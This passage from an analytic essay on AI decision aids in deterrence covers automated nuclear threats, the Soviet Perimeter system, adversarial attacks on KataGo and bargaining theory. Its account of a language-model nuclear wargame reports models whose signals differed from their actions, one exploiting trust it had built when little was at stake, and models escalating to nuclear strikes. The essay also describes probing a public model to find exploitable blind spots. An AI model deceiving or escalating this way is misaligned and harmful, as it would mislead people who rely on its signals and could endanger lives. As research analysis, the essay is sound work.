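Brams and Kilgour suggest that something like this happened. Israel threatened to attack from 2012 onwards but never did, probably because it had good intelligence on Iran's programme and Iran knew it was being watched. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because they ranked the outcomes after the event and had no measurement of p. They also accept that economic sanctions, which the game leaves out, seem to have been a major reason for Iran to settle. The peace didn't last, and there was a war in 2026.

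The game is more useful for showing how catastrophe affects deterrence. Suppose any attack would be ruinous for Iran, worth −9 if it had been building a weapon and −10 if it hadn't. The threshold, the forecast accuracy above which restraint is Iran's better choice, then falls from 75 to 54 per cent. A worse war strengthens the case for restraint because the side that builds suffers disaster when the forecast is right, whereas in Chicken the firm side suffers it when the forecast is wrong. The threshold can rise, however, if a mistaken attack is far worse for Iran than a justified one. If a mistaken attack is worth −10 and a justified one 2, it rises to 93 per cent. Iran then has little to gain from restraint unless it can trust Israel to recognise it.

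Being predictable can make an assurance believable as well as a threat. In the island example, this is a reason to let A see that B's aid advises against a provocative step, such as secretly stationing missiles there. A would then have less reason to attack the island to prevent that step.

Brams and Kilgour's other case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Many analysts have treated it as a game of Chicken, in which the Soviet Union chose whether to withdraw its missiles from Cuba and the United States chose between a naval blockade and an air strike. In Chicken, an American government that expected the Soviets to withdraw would have bombed anyway, to win outright. Brams and Kilgour argue that Kennedy instead preferred the blockade if the missiles were leaving and the air strike if they were staying. His brother Robert feared that a sudden attack would look like "a Pearl Harbor in reverse".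 Given Kennedy's preferences, the Soviets do better to withdraw as long as American forecasts of their choice are right more than half the time.

The two versions of the crisis differ only in what A, the predictor, wants, and that determines whether B can safely be predictable. B can let A see that it is ready for a quiet settlement if A would be satisfied with one, but if A wants the island, the same information gives A a reason to push harder.

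### Can a decision change a forecast that already exists?

Brams and Kilgour assume that Iran goes by the averages, which many philosophers would question. Israel has already made its forecast by the time Iran chooses, so nothing Iran does can change it, and building is one point better for Iran whatever the forecast was. On that reasoning, Iran should build even if p is 99 per cent. The conflict between this argument and the one from averages is known as Newcomb's problem, which Brams and Kilgour mention in a footnote.

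This is a smaller difficulty for Iran, because a weapons programme takes years and Israel would keep watching, so a decision to build would soon alter the forecast. It is more serious for a forecast based on a public model. A's analysts may have finished questioning the model months before the crisis, and nothing B's leader decides on the day will change the answers they collected. If those answers led A to expect B to give way, A will stand firm, and B's leader must then choose between giving way and a collision. B benefits from a firm aid only if A's analysts could find the same firmness in the public model when they questioned it.

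### Handing the threat to a machine

In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". His colleagues around the table repeated the last word. Schelling doubted that the United States should rely on a ritual like that, but he understood its appeal. Most threats of terrible harm are less credible because the target expects the other side to reconsider when the time comes and offer what Schelling's children called "one more chance". A machine that launches by itself would remove that hope.

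Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether people find automated nuclear threats more believable than threats a leader must choose to carry out. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other he announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked in this way, and said whether Britain should take part in the attack.

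In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Automation raised their estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent, although between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. Automation also raised their estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by over 13 points. That may partly explain why they were more willing to back down, but it is also a reason against owning such a system.

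The second study, run in February 2024 with about 1,060 people, removed a sentence saying outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put both versions of the threat to 117 Members of Parliament. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent either way, so automation did not make the threat more credible. Yet their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. If the second explanation is right, automation worked mainly by giving politicians an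 excuse to back down, rather than by committing Putin to carry out the threat.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, found that explicit nuclear threats, whether automated or not, were more believable and more effective than vague ones. A government may therefore be able to get some of the benefits of automation just by saying clearly what it will do.

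For a real crisis, the most important detail is that the researchers told participants the threat was genuine. In the automated version, British and American intelligence agencies "confirm" that Putin has given the order and that the system "has been turned on". No government would have such certainty. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that a state would be very unlikely to share its source code, for fear that the enemy would find a weakness in it. The state would also have a reason to bluff, since a false announcement might bring the same benefit without the risk. They think that even partial belief could make an adversary hesitate. But if the effect shrinks in proportion to belief, someone who sees a 50 per cent chance that the system exists would raise their estimate by about 6 points instead of 12.

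B has the same problem with its aid. B could announce that the aid always recommends sending escorts. A could test that claim on the public model, but a favourable result would show only that the claim is plausible. To prove it, B would have to let A inspect the fielded aid, and A could then search it for weaknesses.

### The Soviet system that nobody announced

The closest historical example of an automated nuclear threat is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which dates from the 1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz write that once officers had switched it on, the system checked radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it tested the communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who still had to press a button but was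 cut off from anyone who might have told him not to. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), "command missiles" would then have taken off and radioed launch orders to any surviving Soviet weapons.

If Perimeter's only purpose had been to deter Americans, the Soviet Union should have announced it. But the military didn't even tell Yuli Kvitsinsky, then the lead Soviet arms negotiator. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported in 2009 that experts had written about the system since the early 1990s, but that senior officials in both countries were still reluctant to discuss it. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey said he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that".

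The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation of why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. They were secretive by habit, and they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable it. Thompson was more interested in another reason, that they had built it "to deter themselves". A leader who doubts that his forces can retaliate after an attack is under pressure to launch at the first alarm. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is dead, he can wait to see whether the alarm is false. This works even if the adversary doesn't know the system exists. Perimeter may have improved crisis stability by making Soviet leaders more patient, while adding almost nothing to the credibility of their threats.

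Perimeter has become less secret since then. In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to trace a large building project at the system's command site in the Urals. The next day, the Russian government's newspaper repeated the findings in Есина (2026), *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"*. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, accepts that Russia has upgraded the site but rejects the word "reactivated" because nobody ever switched the system off. He adds that "Dead Hand" is a name for a whole approach to command, designed since the early 1970s around retaliating after an attack has landed.

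B hides its fielded aid out of habit and for fear of interference, so the aid can't deter A directly. The Soviet Perimeter system was in much the same position, but unlike Perimeter, B's aid has a public version that its adversary can rent.

### Advice that a leader can reject

A decision aid commits its owner much less than an automated system does. Even automation leaves some choice, as Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge, since people have to design the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it. With an aid, B's leader can read the recommendation to send escorts and reject it, without embarrassment if the advice is secret.

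Governments have found ways to make refusal harder without using a machine. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack even if the government gave no order, and to treat any order to stop as false. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier that if the country was attacked, any instruction to stop fighting was enemy propaganda. Both instructions bound people by ruling out the reconsideration an adversary might hope for. An aid's recommendation does the opposite, because it is meant for a leader to consider.

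Advice can become more binding if officials start treating it as policy. In October 1962, Kennedy declared that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Schelling thought this statement made such a response somewhat more likely, even if Kennedy had meant it as rhetoric, because officials would have taken it as an instruction. B's staff could come to treat their aid's usual answer the same way and move escort ships into position before the leader has decided anything. A might learn more from where those ships are than from the public model.

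How much the leader's freedom to reject the aid's advice weakens the threat depends on what A stands to lose. Suppose the aid always advises B to open fire if A's ships cross a certain line, and the leader follows that advice 70 per cent of the time. An automated system would fire 99 per cent of the time. If A values an unopposed crossing at +10 and being fired on at −4, crossing is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = +0.2 against the leader, and 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 4 = −3.86 against the automated system. A would therefore cross if the leader made the decision, but not if the system did. But if A values being fired on at −100, crossing is worth −67 even against the leader. A 70 per cent chance of being fired on is then enough to deter A, and B's leader can still hold fire if the ships turn out to have crossed the line by mistake.

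## When does being predictable invite exploitation?

A forecast that deters A from stopping food ships can also show A which other actions are safe. If the public model advises B to wait when A inspects cargoes, turns back fuel tankers or boards fishing boats, A can expect to do all of those things without B's navy intervening.

### Staying just below the line

Diplomats use the term "salami tactics" for taking something from the other side in steps so small that no single step seems worth a fight. Schelling's example is a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before, and then he starts to wade. Before long, his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

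Suppose A is considering five small steps against B, each worth 1 to A, and knows that B will not respond to any of them. A can take all five and gain 5 without risk. Now suppose B has no fixed threshold for responding, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of drawing a response. If A takes all five, the chance of at least one response is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If A would lose 20 from a response, even the first step has a negative expected value: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

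A can use the public model both to find the line and to rehearse the approach. A's analysts can describe the fifth step to it as a sudden change or as the latest in a series that B has tolerated. If the model recommends escorts for the sudden version and waiting for the gradual one, A knows to go slowly.

### Threats that leave something to chance

B has difficulty defending against small steps. It might lose 100 in a war but only 1 if a freighter is turned back, so A won't believe a threat to start a war over one freighter. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which B raises the risk of war instead of threatening to start one. For example, B might send patrol boats to manoeuvre close to A's ships at night. The danger comes from things that neither leader fully controls, such as a collision, a garbled order or a frightened captain.

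Even a very small risk of war can deter. If A would also lose 100 in a war, a 1 per cent chance of war makes a step worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to A, which is just enough to stop it. If A goes ahead anyway, B's expected loss is 1, about the value of the freighter. This makes the threat believable, unlike a threat of certain war. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope where each step makes a slip more likely, rather than a cliff edge where a person can stand safely.

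A can know the odds exactly and still be unable to exploit them. If probing shows that B's aid recommends opening fire one time in ten after each small step, A still faces a 41 per cent chance of at least one such recommendation over five steps. A can exploit an aid that always gives the same advice for the same events, because some steps are then completely safe. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini was more consistent in this way than DeepSeek, so it would be easier to exploit through small steps.

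Suppose A hasn't yet found a fixed line, which is equally likely to lie at any of ten steps. Taking the first five steps carries a 50 per cent risk of crossing it, but once a step has proved safe, A can repeat it without risk. If the response depends on chance instead, repeating a step is still risky. If A's ships face a 1 per cent risk of a clash each day, they have a 26 per cent chance of at least one clash in a month, even if they never move any closer.

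The usual objection to vague red lines is that they invite misjudgement. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States fought to defend the South. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered, but a plain commitment to South Korea would have left less doubt about how the United States would respond.

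Suppose A gains 1 from a step if B does not respond and loses 10 if B does. A should then hold back when the chance of a response is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If the true chance is 30 per cent but A thinks it is 5, A will go ahead, and nearly one attempt in three will end in a clash that neither side wanted and that a clear line would have prevented. Leaving the response to chance therefore works only on an adversary that estimates the chance correctly or too high, and B is also harmed by the clash.

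Probing worsens this if it makes a vague line look clear. A's analysts might ask the public model about cargo inspections 3,000 times and never see it recommend force. They could then report that it almost certainly recommends force less than once in 1,000 answers. But B's fielded aid may differ from the public model, and B's leader may reject the aid's advice, so the chance that B's ships open fire could easily be 5 or 10 per cent without the test revealing it.

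### Pressing a side that counsels restraint

A can also exploit a general tendency without looking for a line. If B's adviser counsels restraint in almost every situation, A can press hard and expect B to back down. The fullest evidence comes from a tournament between language models in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

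On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A full conventional assault scored 80 and a first nuclear strike on a military target 450. Payne gave the models only verbal descriptions of the actions. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game.

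Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline would win. The table's win and loss counts exclude games that models played against themselves. Forecast error is the average distance between the forecast and the opponent's action on Payne's scale. An action "matched" its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

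| Model | Won–lost, open-ended | Won–lost, deadline | Forecast error | Actions that matched signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 85 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 97 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 149 | 50% |

The forecast errors are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. A model that forecast a diplomatic protest (3) when its opponent launched a full-scale assault (80) would be wrong by only 77 points, which is less than Claude's average error. But each step up from a first nuclear strike (450) to a threat to destroy cities (850) adds at least 125 points. The share of forecasts within 50 points of the actual action is more informative. It was 66 per cent for Claude, 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. On average, GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponents' actions were 43 points too low, while Gemini's were 55 points too high.

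In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted on it. Its average action scored 78, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini, and it lost every game against them. Over the whole tournament, opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" 51 per cent of the time, more often than any other model's. Payne argues that this credibility hurt GPT-5.2 because opponents escalated, expecting it not to follow.

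The ratings support this less clearly than the results do. In the open-ended games alone, GPT-5.2's figure was 43 per cent, slightly below Claude's 46. It rose to 67 per cent in the games with deadlines, where GPT-5.2 escalated. Rivals in the open-ended games seem to have trusted its restraint and discounted its threats. It made 241 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), compared with Claude's 34. In one open-ended game, Claude's notes described GPT-5.2 as a systematic bluffer.

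Restraint did no such harm when both sides practised it. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, the game ran for all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. So whether a restrained adviser is a liability depends on what the adversary wants, as it did for the predictor in Brams and Kilgour's games.

### When the deadline came

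When time was running out, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200, and it won 75 per cent of its games. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17 per cent of the open-ended ones. In a shorter account of the tournament, Payne quotes its reasoning before one attack, which was that conventional options alone were unlikely to win back the lost territory and that the risk was high but rational when survival was at stake.

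GPT-5.2's rivals often failed to predict that it would escalate late in the game. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and was close to outright victory. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier nuclear threats as a sign of weakening resolve and expected another demonstration. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and won. In a 20-turn game, Gemini forecast on turn 19 that GPT-5.2 would stay with conventional forces. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and a random accident built into the game then turned them into all-out nuclear war.

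In another game with a deadline, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Gemini's information about earlier turns was accurate but misleading, because GPT-5.2 could wait on those turns and still recover later, while waiting on the last turn meant certain defeat.

A record of behaviour can therefore mislead most when the stakes change, which is also when a mistake does the most harm. Suppose 95 of every 100 decisions are routine, and A forecasts 95 per cent of those correctly. The other five are last chances, and A forecasts only one of them correctly. A's overall accuracy is still 91 per cent, so its analysts could truthfully report an excellent record despite being wrong about four of the five decisions that might start a war.

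Claude's record misled its opponents in another way. When its actions scored below 200, they matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time between 200 and 500, and 60 per cent above 500. Opponents could see its last five signals and actions but did not adjust. Payne describes this as building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. A government could do the same on purpose, so A should be wary of a long run of mild responses to trivial incidents.

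Unlike Gemini, which mostly had to judge GPT-5.2 from its recent behaviour, A's analysts can ask the public model what it would recommend on the last day. Payne similarly argues that a model that looks restrained without a deadline also needs safety testing with one. But A must first know that B faces a deadline. If the island's grain will run out on March 1 and only B's staff know this, A may keep asking about an ordinary day in February.

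### How much the tournament can show

Twelve games are few, but GPT-5.2's reversal is probably more than luck. If its six wins were spread at random across those games, the chance of all six falling in the eight with deadlines would be only about 3 per cent. The evidence that rivals' forecasts got worse under deadlines is weaker. Payne's main text links the average errors to the open-ended games, but the detailed table covers the whole tournament, so this evidence comes from individual games rather than a comparison of error rates.

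We also can't separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that came with them. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In some of the games with deadlines, players were told that their regime would fall, or that survival required a nuclear attack before the enemy launched its own. Payne acknowledges this problem but thinks the models' behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to suggest that time pressure mattered. The victory rule may also have mattered, since League and Dawson saw nuclear war only after they gave one side an explicit goal.

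The scoring rules also took territory from a side that repeatedly chose milder actions, whatever its opponent believed about it. Real crises sometimes work that way, but a blockader that sinks a food ship may lose allies and trade instead of gaining ground. GPT-5.2's defeats in open-ended games therefore show that restraint loses when the rules reward escalation, but they are much weaker evidence that an adversary would gain by pressuring a restrained government.

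A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to the games' random accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and none could become milder. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because an accident replaced a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. The objection is fair, though those two choices were already a final nuclear warning and a campaign of tactical strikes. Accidents also distorted the record that opponents relied on. They occurred in 46 turns, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

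All the games were in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes, and newer models have replaced all three players. The players also acted as leaders, whereas B's aid would only advise one. Payne argues in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already help shape what human strategists discuss. Panda and Reddie reply that such games provide data about language models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This objection matters less to A, because the model is one of the things A wants to forecast, but A would still have to work out what B's leader would do with the advice.

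### Finding mistakes that strong play hides

So far A has exploited tendencies that B could find by questioning its own aid. An adversary might also search for mistakes that nobody has noticed. Researchers searched for such mistakes in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo by having it play against a fixed copy. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters, which resembles the access A has through an API. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

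Amateur Go players easily beat the attacker, but it defeated KataGo by luring the program into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

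The risk for B is that its aid gives good advice in every ordinary test but has a similar blind spot. A might find a sequence of moves that leads the aid to report a stable situation and advise patience until A's troops are ashore. Testing the aid on typical crises would be unlikely to reveal this, just as years of games against strong opponents had not revealed the ring.

A would also need the trick to work on B's version of the model, not just the public one. The Go results are mixed on whether such tricks transfer. When the attacking program played other superhuman programs without further training, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the program's games. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and also beat Leela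 Zero. A trick may therefore transfer better between systems when a person understands it than when a program repeats it automatically.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, one updated version had beaten the original attacker in all 50 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that version, and the attacker won 47 per cent of games with KataGo playing at a superhuman setting.

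In a follow-up, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them:

| Defence | Result against a new attacker |
|---|---|
| More practice from ring positions | KataGo's May 2024 version lost 56% of games, even when it searched very deeply |
| Nine rounds of training against improving attackers | The final version lost 81% of games with a moderate search, but only 4% with a search eight times larger |
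| A different kind of neural network | The new program lost 78% of games, even when it searched very deeply |

Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against an attack that never changes takes little computing. Finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing as the defence itself in the nine-round experiment. So B could probably correct a weakness it knew about, but A could look for another as long as it could keep questioning a close copy of the corrected aid.

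Much of this does not carry over to crises. In Go, the rules are fixed, every game has a clear winner, and the attacker can lose as often as it likes while it learns. A can rehearse thousands of times against a public model, but it cannot learn from those rehearsals whether B's government would have fallen into the trap. Even a novice Go player can learn to defend against the ring, so B's officers may also see what the aid misses.

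In a real crisis, A gets one attempt, or at most a few. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 72 per cent of its Go games against the deepest search they tried. Suppose that taking the island is worth 10 to A and that a failed attempt leads to a war worth −100. A trick that works 72 per cent of the time then has an expected value of 0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 100 = −20.8. It would have to work more than 91 per cent of the time to be worth trying, and A could not measure its success rate without trying it on B.

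## What happens when each side can predict the other?

So far A has done all the forecasting. But B's analysts can also question the models that A's staff use, and then each government may know a good deal about the advice the other is getting. That could either prevent or start a war that neither wants.

### How better information could prevent a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should nearly always be better for both sides than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments sometimes fail to find one. In his simplest example, two players can either agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight, with an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

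More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning a war, and let c_A and c_B be each side's losses from fighting, whoever wins. A will accept any share above p − c_A, and B will let A have any share below p + c_B. The bargaining range is the space between them. Fighting always involves some loss, so this range always exists if both sides believe the same p, the prize is divisible and neither side enjoys gambling.

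Now suppose the prize is control of the island's trade, A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A demands at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, but B will concede at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so there is no deal. A deal becomes possible once the estimates are within 0.2 of each other, which is the two sides' combined loss from fighting. If A comes down to 0.6 and B goes up to 0.45, A will accept 0.5 and B will concede as much as 0.55.

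Fearon thinks a disagreement of this sort helped cause the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better spies, and it knew how much its own army had improved. But it couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

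Whether seeing each other's AI assessments would have closed the gap depends on its cause. Two governments may disagree because they have different information or because the same information is hard to interpret. A public model could help with interpretation. If analysts on both sides ask related models to assess the same published facts, the models' answers will probably be closer than the assessments of two general staffs working alone. But the public model has no access to B's secrets, and Fearon argues that only secrets can sustain a disagreement between fully rational governments.

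A would need the assessment from B's fielded aid to learn why B is so confident. Suppose A steals it and finds that B rates A's chances at 0.4 because B knows A's ships can stay on station for only ten days. A lowers its own estimate, and a deal becomes possible. But A could also send for supply ships, which would make B's estimate of 0.4 out of date. B can foresee this, so it has the same reason to hide its assessment as Japan had for hiding its plan.

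### Forecasting how much the other side minds war

War can also start when both sides agree on who would win, if A doesn't know how much B minds fighting. A can't reliably find this out by asking B. On July 21, 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. German leaders discounted this because Russia had a reason to say it whether or not it was true, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A public model's answers may be a better guide than such a statement, because B didn't choose them to impress A.

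Suppose A can seize part of the trade, and B must then accept the loss or fight. A would win a war with probability 0.5, and the war would cost A 0.1. It would cost B either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. If A seizes 0.6, B will accept the loss in either case. If A seizes 0.8, B will accept the loss if its cost of war is 0.3 and fight otherwise.

If there is a 60 per cent chance that B's cost is high, seizing 0.8 is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 to A. That beats a safe 0.6, so A takes the risk and 40 per cent of crises end in war. If A also has a forecast of B's cost that is right 80 per cent of the time, it seizes 0.8 only when the forecast is for a high cost. War then follows only when that forecast is wrong, in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 per cent of crises.

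The same forecast can also cause a war that would not otherwise have happened. If the chance that B's cost is high is only 40 per cent, seizing 0.8 is worth 0.56 to A, so without a forecast A settles for 0.6 and there is no war. With the forecast, A seizes 0.8 whenever it predicts that B's cost is high, and in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 per cent of crises it is wrong and has to fight. So a forecast emboldens an A that would otherwise have been careful, even though it restrains one that would have gambled. B can lose even without a war, because a B whose cost is high now keeps 0.2 of its trade instead of 0.4.

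### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even if both sides knew everything, Fearon's other main cause of war, the commitment problem, would remain. In a commitment problem, there is a deal both sides prefer to war, but one of them will have a reason to break it later.

Suppose the trade is worth 1 a year for two years and A's navy is growing. A would win a war this year with probability 0.3, and next year with probability 0.7. The winner keeps all the trade from then on, and fighting costs each side 0.1. War now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to B. If B waits, the most A can offer is all of this year's trade, worth 1, and next year A will be strong enough to leave B only 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2 to B, so B attacks now. A promise to leave B 0.4 next year would make both better off than fighting, but nothing would stop A from taking 0.8 when the time comes.

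Forecasting can make this worse. B's analysts might query the model A uses and find that it always recommends that a stronger A demand 0.8 next year. A recommendation to keep the promise would reassure B only slightly, because A can change its model before then. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the same problem in the race to build superhuman AI and argues that it creates a significant risk of war before one state builds it.

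An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does, and war still costs each side 0.1. A needs at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to leave B alone, and B will concede at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the odds were even whoever attacked first, the range would run from 0.4 to 0.6. Here it is a single point, and a slightly larger advantage would eliminate it. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars, since the powers of 1914 had been at peace for some time with the same weapons. He thinks a narrow range mainly leaves less room for other kinds of mistakes.

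### When a better warning is more dangerous

Suppose that B loses 60 if it strikes first, 100 if it absorbs A's first strike, and nothing if there is peace. If B believes A will attack with probability q, B expects to lose 100q by waiting. Striking first is therefore better for B when q is above 0.6.

B's aid watches for signs that A is about to attack. In crises like this one, A really is about to attack 5 per cent of the time. The aid gives a warning in 90 per cent of those cases, but also in 10 per cent of the cases where A is planning nothing. The chance that a warning is right is:

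(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

That is well below 0.6, so B waits. If a better aid cuts false alarms to 1 per cent, the same sum gives 0.83, and B should strike. Better prediction produces fewer false warnings, but it also makes each warning worth acting on:

| False-alarm rate | Warnings in 1,000 crises | Chance that a warning is right | Mistaken first strikes by B |
|---|---|---|---|
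| 10% | 140 | 32% | 0 |
| 3% | 74 | 61% | 28 or 29 |
| 1% | 55 | 83% | 9 or 10 |
| 0.1% | 46 | 98% | 1 |

The most dangerous aid in the table is the one that is only just accurate enough for B to believe its warnings. B still gains from it. B loses an average of 5 per crisis if it ignores every warning, but 4.9 if it acts on warnings from the 3 per cent aid and 3.8 if it acts on those from the 1 per cent aid. B therefore has a reason to buy the aid and follow it, and A suffers the mistaken attacks.

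Real leaders have more choices than striking and waiting, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack, assumed above to be 5 per cent. The sums are most useful for comparing a crisis with ordinary times. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) notes six false alarms at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, between 1978 and 1980. None of them started a war. If the chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in 10,000, a warning from the 1 per cent aid is right less than 1 per cent of the time, and officers are wise to doubt it. In the crisis above, the same warning is right 83 per cent of the time. Years of harmless false alarms in ordinary times are therefore poor evidence about how people will respond to one in a crisis.

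The figures also change once A can study B's aid. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, points out that a warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and that for a given amount of money, guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. If A learns from a related public model which movements look like an attack, it can avoid them, either to spare B a false alarm or to hide a real attack. Suppose avoiding them cuts detection from 90 to 30 per cent while false alarms stay at 1 per cent. A warning is then right only 61 per cent of the time, and the chance of an attack when the aid reports nothing rises from 0.5 to 3.6 per cent.

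If both sides have the aid with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and neither wants war, there is about a 2 per cent chance that at least one aid gives a false alarm. Suppose B's aid does, and B prepares to strike. A's aid will probably detect the preparations, and its warning will be correct. Better detection makes this second warning more likely.

B's choice depends heavily on the gap between its loss from striking first (60) and its loss from absorbing a first strike (100). Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that forces able to survive an attack are insurance against false alarms. If B would lose only 70 by absorbing a first strike, it should wait unless it is at least 86 per cent sure of an attack, so the 83 per cent warning would no longer justify striking first.

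### What people do with a secret advantage

These calculations assume that leaders act according to the odds. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people behave when they can interfere with an enemy's nuclear forces or the enemy can interfere with theirs. Between 2018 and 2020 they ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. More than half the players were professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and 71 per cent were American. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", with roles such as head of state and minister of defence.

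The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first had a cyber exploit, a way into the enemy's nuclear command network that would probably stop the enemy from launching for a while. The second learned that the enemy had such an exploit against them. The third had both the exploit and this weakness, and the fourth had neither. The briefing described the exploit and the weakness in almost the same cautious words.

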